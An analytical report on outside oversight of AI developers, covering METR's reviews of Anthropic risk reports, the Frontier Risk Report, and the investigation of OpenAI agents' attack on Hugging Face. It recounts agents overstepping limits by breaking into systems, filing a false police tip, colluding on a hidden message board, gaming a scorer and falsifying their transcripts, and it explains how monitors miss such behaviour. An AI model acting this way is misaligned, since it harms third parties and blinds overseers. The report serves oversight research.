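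The case that attracted most attention was a false tip to the police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

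| Case | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth security incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
| First three security incidents | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July 2026 | Up to about 3 months |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |

The October report is also harder to use statistically than the July one. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed, and the share of runs in which such behaviour appeared. Anthropic said it left out names and some details at the affected organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons to withhold names, but they do not explain the missing totals.

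OpenAI moved towards regular disclosure at about the same time. On 16 September it published six incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) notes that these were the first reports under a new disclosure framework. Comparing the six incidents with the roughly 1,000 alerts of March would not show whether the agents' behaviour had improved, because the March figure counted everything a monitor had flagged at a certain level, including tests, while the September figure counted incidents that OpenAI had written up for the public.

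### Candour and late discovery

These disclosures can be read as evidence of candour. When Anthropic published its first three incidents, neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed the intrusion. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only from the company, and then found that their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet in both cases with little risk of exposure, but it published anyway, and the police publicly called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

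Most of that delay was in detection. Of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about it. Three days after finding the first three incidents, the company notified its partner and began notifying the victims, and it published three days after that. In the cases outsiders know about, then, the main weakness was in finding misbehaviour rather than admitting it. Outsiders cannot measure these delays for cases that a company found and did not publish.

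Anthropic's later disclosures are somewhat weaker evidence of candour than its first, in July. METR might have come across the fourth incident itself. The operator of a web service that Claude had used to get around limits on one of its tools had also contacted Anthropic before the October report. Neither fact suggests that Anthropic would otherwise have stayed silent.

The dates also show that the earlier reports were incomplete. The January incident happened before Anthropic published its February risk report, but nobody at the company noticed it until about six months after the report came out. Even a completely honest report could not have included it, so strong evidence that a developer is candid does not show that its count of incidents is complete.

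If a company typically takes two to seven months to find an incident, its report on the latest half-year will leave out some incidents, and the count for that period should rise as the company finds more. A developer could publish four dates for every incident: when it happened, when staff found it, when they told those affected, and when they told the public. Readers could then estimate how many recent incidents had yet to be found, as epidemiologists adjust the latest case counts for slow reporting.

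There is little reason so far to think that either company's list of incidents is complete. Outsiders prompted several of the discoveries by publishing an incident of their own, asking for transcripts or complaining, and Anthropic was still conducting its review when it published the October report. Rijo notes that the company was only then scanning its internal use of Claude and a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts.

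## Outside reviews of company reports and questionnaires

In the lightest form of outside check, an assessor reads a developer's internal report, asks the company questions and publishes a judgement. The assessor can read passages that the public version omits and ask for the evidence behind a claim, but normally does not search the company's transcripts. METR's *Updates* list five such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

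Those reports address whether the models could contribute to a catastrophe, which is a broader question than how often agents misbehave. But Anthropic's answers depend partly on what its tests and monitors have found, so a reviewer has to judge whether the company found little misbehaviour because there was little or because it searched badly.

### The first review

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. They argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

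METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked the report. On 20 August Anthropic gave METR a draft that included the passages it planned to redact. It also supplied a draft internal review and sample data from earlier tests. METR then listed the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform on tests during training. Anthropic answered every item, but METR could not publish the answers.

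In one of those answers, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out and still act on them, and a monitor that reads its reasoning will then miss them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR said its questions had helped Anthropic notice miscommunication among its staff.

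METR also tried to check the answers against what employees knew. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could arrange private interviews with people who had not seen the company's answers. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. One interview provides very little evidence. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew that an answer was false and would say so, interviewing one at random would have a 10% chance of exposing it, compared with 88% for interviewing 20.

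An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Two of METR's three remaining significant issues were that Opus 4 could have bad goals that it did not write about, and that it could recognise a test without mentioning this in its reasoning, in which case good behaviour on tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as tampering with safety research. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

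METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting incidents and sharing them with reviewers, so that claims of finding no concerning incidents would be more convincing. Nine months later, Anthropic searched its security tests and found the first three of its break-ins.

A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to review METR's text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. METR judged the redactions in Anthropic's own report to be small and justified, and confirmed that the public version marked each one. This check is useful to ordinary readers, who cannot tell whether a redacted passage contains a trade secret or a weak argument.

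When it announced the review, METR acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's claims on good faith, and that its own review practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the process. For example, METR's question exposed the error about the chain of thought only because Anthropic was willing to investigate and admit it. A dishonest company could have repeated its first answer, and METR would have had only one interview as evidence against that answer.

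### The reviews of 2026

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It had read five passages withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR again accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was that Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests for misaligned behaviour, might not be sensitive enough. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed and suspected that there was more. It also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

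Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published one review of the original and another of the revision, and recommended the first. This is good practice because a review of the original is better evidence of the standard the developer reached by itself, while a review of the revision shows how good the report became with an assessor's help.

METR's next review, in May, was harsher. It concerned the risk that Opus 4.6 might automate research and development, rather than misbehaviour, but it shows what a close reader can find. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and on that evidence alone would probably have rejected the conclusion that the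 risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the higher estimate of misalignment risk in Anthropic's August report to the recent security incidents. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was the material METR reviewed that autumn that bore most directly on agents' misbehaviour, because it has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use.

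METR had the least access for Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which relied solely on the internal report and which they called relatively lightweight. They could assess whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its description of the monitoring, but not whether the monitoring worked as described. Five days before they published the review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, but the reviewers had started work under the old terms.

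Those terms allowed Anthropic to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues said its feedback led only to minor changes and altered none of their conclusions. Their statement is reassuring about this review, but an unused veto is hard to interpret in general because readers would not see a review that a company had vetoed. Assessors may also write more cautiously when they know the company can block publication.

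METR had much more information for its November review. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other company data. METR had obtained these for a separate study of research acceleration, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from that study. Anthropic thought the risk might begin to grow once AI doubled the pace of the company's progress, and in August it had said that this was not yet happening. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

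Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review, but METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether any of its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for its agreement to be strong evidence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under financial auditing standards, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. METR's harsh review in May and its disagreement with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold are some evidence that it is not lenient. But it accepted in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026 that the risk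 was low, and a reader who cannot see the evidence cannot easily tell whether those verdicts were fair or lenient.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) proposes that assessors publish as much of the evidence behind their judgements as possible. Outside scientists could then check the assessors' reasoning and notice which assessors were too easy on companies, though they would still have to trust that assessors were not lying. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, also thinks that verification is partly premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. Self-reports have the same problem. An assessor can check the claim that a monitor examined 99% of runs last month much more easily than the claim that monitoring is "effective".

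### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* depended less on a company's own argument. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally, whether or not a new model was about to be released. According to a web summary of the report, each company answered a detailed questionnaire. The companies also let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, meaning the reasoning as the model wrote it rather than an edited summary.

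METR examined whether agents inside these companies had the means to start a "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. However, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

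Another web summary, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), states that the evidence on motive included 44 documented incidents. METR took them from public documents such as system cards, from companies' private reports and from cheating it had seen in its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond the user's intent and how much the agent had done to avoid detection. On long tasks, agents had cheated in at least 16% of the runs that seemed successful. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish, or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

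Companies had noticed and chosen to disclose all of the 44 incidents except those from METR's own tests, so the incidents cannot show how often agents misbehave.

The report is therefore strongest where METR could gather evidence itself, as it did on the models' abilities. METR depended more on the companies' accounts of their monitoring, although it also examined some systems and found gaps. It also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic had given METR a wrong answer on a closely related subject the year before.

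The publication terms gave METR more freedom than it had in its earlier reviews. METR sent each company a private report, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. No company had the right to approve the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could leave without an announcement until it approved the release of its non-public information. Four companies stayed, so readers can't tell whether a fifth dropped out, and a company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to leave.

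Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. It did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details. METR added that its need for good relations with companies affected how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

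These concessions probably did little to weaken the main conclusion, which METR stands by and could support with its own tests. But they make the report much less useful to a customer or regulator who wants to know which of the four companies has the weakest monitoring.

### Levels of assurance

Readers could weigh such reports more easily if assessors used a common scale for how much they were able to check. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. The last column of the table shows what a reader could justifiably conclude from an audit at each level.

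| Level | What the auditor examines | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The system is as described, if the company's information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the whole company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The company's practices probably match its claims, though it could still have misled the auditor |
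| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Serious deception is less likely, but still possible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect any deception that would matter to the result | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important |

Auditors should get more access at higher levels, which may include access to models' inner workings, training processes, records of computer use, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as the baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. If they are right, no audit available today can rule out serious deception by a determined company.

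METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are closest to AAL-1, although they concern more than one system. The Frontier Risk Report had the company-wide scope of AAL-2, but METR still relied on the companies' statements for some important facts. Three of the proposal's authors work at METR, and others work at organisations that might sell or perform audits. They have relevant expertise, but also an interest in demand for auditing.

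Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to lapse when those conditions change. This would have helped readers of the Frontier Risk Report, which appeared on 19 May, two months after the assessment ended, because companies could have had newer models or different monitoring by then. The proposal also calls for extra reviews after serious incidents, and for boards and, in some cases, regulators to receive the full report when the public gets a redacted one.

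### Missing and false records

A careful reader can catch conclusions that go beyond the evidence, miscounted survey answers, and contradictions, but records missing from the report are much harder to detect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a risk report contains a serious reasoning error and, independently, a 20% chance that it relies on incomplete or false records. Before any review, the chance that the report is sound is 64%. If a reviewer who would catch 80% of serious reasoning errors finds none, that chance rises to about 76%. Even a reviewer who would catch every such error could raise it only to 80%, because reading the report does not reduce the risk that the records are incomplete or false.

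In March 2026, METR took some reassurance from Claude Opus 4.6's weeks of public use without a major incident. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's fourth security incident, in January, involved an early version of the same model. METR's remark about public use was still correct, but METR might well have been less confident if it had known about the incident. Anthropic did not know about it either, so even a completely honest answer to METR's questions, or to the questionnaire for the Frontier Risk Report, would have left it out.

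False records cause a similar problem. If a transcript does not match what an agent did, as METR and Redwood Research found in the Hugging Face case, the developer may repeat the error in good faith. The reviewer will then read a consistent but incorrect account.

Outside commentators have to make a similar assumption about completeness. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found the August report moderately encouraging, provided that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst. A reviewer who has only documents must also assume that the company has found the worst.

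## The investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside assessors read the transcripts of the agents responsible. The assessors could then check some of OpenAI's claims against its records, whereas METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports had relied mostly on Anthropic's account of its records.

### The incident

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began a series of runs of ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it had meant to isolate from one another. The test's makers estimate that the specified flaw offers no way into 30–40% of the target programs,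 which means that many of the agents had impossible tasks.

Agents stuck on these tasks found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

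Between 11 and 13 July the agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's computing infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI says in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, and it disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

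### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI and the assessors reached an agreement on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them computing credit, and they used about $400,000 of it to analyse the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although this OpenAI model had taken part in the attack and they often found its analysis unreliable. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

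The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It is a fair question, since impossible tasks evidently did push agents towards cheating, but its answer is also the most likely to shift some blame away from the model.

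The agreement excluded several questions at least as important as those it covered. The assessors could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. That makes sense for a study of the Hugging Face attack, but it excludes 19 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, considers that takeover even more concerning than the incident the assessors studied.

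About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The assessors could not run this model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either. Anthropic had rerun Claude with altered evidence, but the assessors could not do the same with OpenAI's model. They could read the reasons the agents had written down, but could not test whether those reasons had driven the agents' actions.

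The assessors also could not search OpenAI's systems. They asked for data, and OpenAI put the datasets together. OpenAI attested that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and the assessors noticed no sign that anything was missing.

Before publication, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The assessors' private report to the company contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 in the published report, so they paraphrased others. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text. One note marks missing context about how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

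### How the data grew

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The assessors started with about 80 transcripts and about 150,000 message board entries, and asked for more. OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of files, but the full copy arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the assessors wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data were and had very little time to examine the larger set.

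OpenAI invited the investigators back to clear up these doubts. They said OpenAI could either supply a much broader set of records or let them publish based on what they had, with a clear description of the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying it would need substantial time to assemble the remaining records.

On their second visit, the assessors estimated how much of the relevant activity their transcripts covered. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the assessors found the agents behind only three of those. Fifteen is a small sample, and OpenAI later found the agents behind three more. But when OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, it also concluded that coverage was low, at about 30%. It then invited the assessors back a third time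 and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had selected these with a simple search for agents that had used the main board, so the assessors could see how the set was chosen.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Estimated share of relevant activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | Unknown |
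| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A little over 90% |

With the larger set, the assessors again drew 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them and believed that agents in the set had written six more. If agents in the set had written only 95% of all messages, a sample would give a result this good about 4% of the time. METR estimated that the set captured a somewhat lower share of activity, just over 90%, because parts of many transcripts were missing.

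This test is much better evidence of completeness than a developer's assurance, because it compares two records produced in different ways. However, it can count only messages that were on the main board when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By then, agents had obtained administrator permissions on the system that held the board. The assessors saw agents try to delete messages and never saw one succeed, but they had no transcripts from the days after 13 July and could not rule out a successful deletion. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though apparently much less.

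The later visits changed both the findings and the confidence in them. The assessors did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. A two-day investigation would not have uncovered this falsification, the most important finding for other checks of this kind.

OpenAI deserves credit for repeating a test that made its data look inadequate and then supplying more. The assessors' freedom to describe the gaps publicly probably helped. A report stating that it covered less than a third of the activity would have done little to reassure anyone, so the company had a reason to fill the gap even though nobody could compel it to.

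### What the two reports contain

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day the assessors published theirs. OpenAI had read the assessors' drafts, but the assessors had not seen OpenAI's report and had no mandate to check it.

The two accounts differ most clearly on the motive for the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. The assessors concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the flags and mostly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the assessors said that nearly all of the agents' effort went into making their flags look legitimate. A company that thinks its agents were stealing answers will guard the answers better, but this does not protect the checking process from agents that already have the answers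 and want to deceive whoever checks their work.

The assessors also described the agents' reasoning about the attack in much more detail. Of 533 agents that were active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% soon joined in. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but went ahead because other agents were doing it or because it might help the group. A few held back from particular actions. One agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a Hugging Face account because it would be social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

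OpenAI's report gives more detail on events before and after the attack, especially what its staff had already seen. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered.

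Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool caught agents in the same test using a message board, and the people who investigated the alert understood roughly what they were seeing. The failure was in escalation, so better detection alone would not have prevented it.

OpenAI also looked for causes in training. It found cases in which a model had cheated or broken into part of its environment and received a reward for the result, which made it more likely to do so again. In one training run that contributed to the main model, such probing of the infrastructure became more common over time, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. These findings are important and unflattering to OpenAI, but the assessors had no chance to test them, or to test OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than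 a day before the breach. That claim may well be true, although it is easier to detect a breach after studying it for a month. OpenAI engaged outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but they were working for OpenAI and its lawyers.

The two reports left some important questions unanswered. No outsider examined why the staff on call let the June run continue, or why OpenAI resumed the tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of one of its services. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its processes. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) was disappointed by the lack of self-reflection on decision-making and safety culture in OpenAI's report. Forlini points out that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. The assessors did not reproduce the prompt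 either, but they summarised its instructions. An agent was to use only the specified flaw and would fail if it used any other approach.

The messages from before 7 July are another gap in what the assessors saw. OpenAI told them that it had switched to a fresh copy of the internal service on 6 July, which erased the earlier message board, and they saw only one transcript from before that date. But OpenAI reports that it preserved the old system's storage when it took the system offline. If so, the earlier messages may still exist, and investigators with a wider mandate could read them.

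### The falsified transcripts

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. METR thinks the true share is somewhat higher, because its search missed at least one case it knew about from elsewhere. The falsifications it found were all small, obvious tests. The agents said they aimed to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. The assessors found no sign that the agents had tried to falsify their chains of thought, in which they often discussed tampering openly.

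The 7% figure covers only agents that had used the message board, where methods of tampering were circulating. These were a small minority of all the agents OpenAI had launched, so the figure does not apply to OpenAI's agents in general. It also includes only what the assessors detected. They looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none, but acknowledged that a sufficiently skilful one might leave no trace in the transcript.

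The finding is still a problem for nearly every check that relies on logs. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour when transcripts are accurate. If agents have falsified the incriminating part of the transcript in 7% of misbehaviour cases, the monitor will catch about 84%. If they have done so in half of the cases, it will catch 45%. The developer's published detection rate could stay at 90% in both situations, because it is based on synthetic attacks that no agent has tampered with. A second team won't help if it reads the same falsified transcripts.

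Investigators can check transcripts against records that the agent could not write to. Hugging Face, the victim in this incident, had its own logs. It reported that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, for instance, and the transcripts show agents losing their access at that time. If an agent misbehaves entirely inside its developer's systems, there is no outside record, so the developer would have to keep one where agents cannot reach it.

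OpenAI's account of the tampering seems to conflict with the assessors'. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, but the assessors found altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. These statements could both be true if the graders and monitors read a different log. But the assessors guessed that a model scoring the test would have read the same kind of transcript as they did. They had not seen OpenAI's report, so they could not raise the discrepancy before publication. A developer that wants outsiders to trust its monitoring should explain which log its monitors read and how it knows that agents cannot alter that log.

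### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics online argued that the terms ruled out real independence. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed the questions, compiled the data and kept a right to redact, and it could decline to invite the same assessors again. One critic objected that no other industry would call such an arrangement independent. Another thought the assessors should have publicly withdrawn once they saw that agents had begun to coordinate before the period for which the assessors had full records. Several praised the assessors' work and blamed OpenAI for the restrictions. One proposed that OpenAI allow the kind of access that air accident investigators have, or that the law require it after sufficiently serious incidents.

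METR conceded in its report that its assessors were aware that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. The assessors nevertheless stand by their substantive claims and conclusions, and they described OpenAI as very forthcoming with answers and data.

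Their worry about deterring developers is reasonable. OpenAI gave the assessors access voluntarily, and if they had insisted on unlimited scope, it might have published only its own report. Then the public would probably still think that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, and might not know that agents had falsified transcripts. But the same argument would justify almost any concession, since some access is nearly always better than none. It also gives the developer most of the bargaining power, because the developer loses little by walking away.

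The findings are some evidence that the assessors were not lenient with OpenAI. They reported that hundreds of its agents had knowingly joined an attack, and they contradicted the company on the motive and apparently on the logs. The terms probably affected which questions the assessors asked more than how they answered them. Readers can put a fair amount of trust in what the report says about the agents' conduct between 7 and 13 July. Its praise for OpenAI's cooperation deserves much less weight, since the assessors had a reason to stay positive about it, and the lack of findings about training, safeguards and management is not evidence that these were sound.

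### What a root-cause investigation would need

Before METR reached its agreement with OpenAI, it set out what it thought a full investigation should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that developers log incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth.

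Such an investigation would first establish what the agents did, under what conditions and with which safeguards running. It would examine how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. It would also assess whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause or only make this form of misbehaviour less likely.

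Answering those questions takes far more access than the assessors had at OpenAI.

| Access that METR wants | What the assessors had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | Most activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July |
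| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, about the agents and the data |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None, because training was out of scope |
| Ablation tests, which remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes | None |

Ablation tests would be the most direct way to check OpenAI's explanation. If the model learned this behaviour from being rewarded for breaking into the training environment, a model trained without those examples should do it much less. METR considers these tests helpful for the most thorough investigations, but not a minimum requirement. It says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

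## Assessors working inside the companies

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI and worked from transcripts the company had compiled for them. They didn't discover that agents had falsified records until their third visit. An embedded assessor works inside a company with access similar to an employee's, and so can return to the same question for months and search the company's systems without waiting for someone to prepare a dataset.

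Choosing what to look at matters as much as having time. Anthropic's first scan of its security tests missed the transcripts that contained a fourth incident, and a visitor who received only the scanned transcripts would have missed that incident too. An embedded assessor could compare the transcripts the company stores with those staff had scanned, and ask about any that were left out. Training records would show whether the company had accidentally rewarded the behaviour. Staff often know where the problems are. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argues in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

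Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as well as the model, such as whether monitors cover every deployment. A test of the finished model doesn't cover internal use or company procedures. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, was preparing to become an embedded assessor when it published this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the main model in the attack was an unreleased research model, so outsiders testing OpenAI's public models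 would not have come across it.

### From pledges to agreements

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In the passage Gyges quotes, Amodei wanted the evaluators to verify that companies keep to their safety practices, to report incidents, and to assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei thought this was the key step in making any promise to slow AI development verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September by pledging "employee-like access" for independent evaluators, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

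Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes the relevant part as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described, this promise is much weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company could arguably keep it by letting an auditor read a report.

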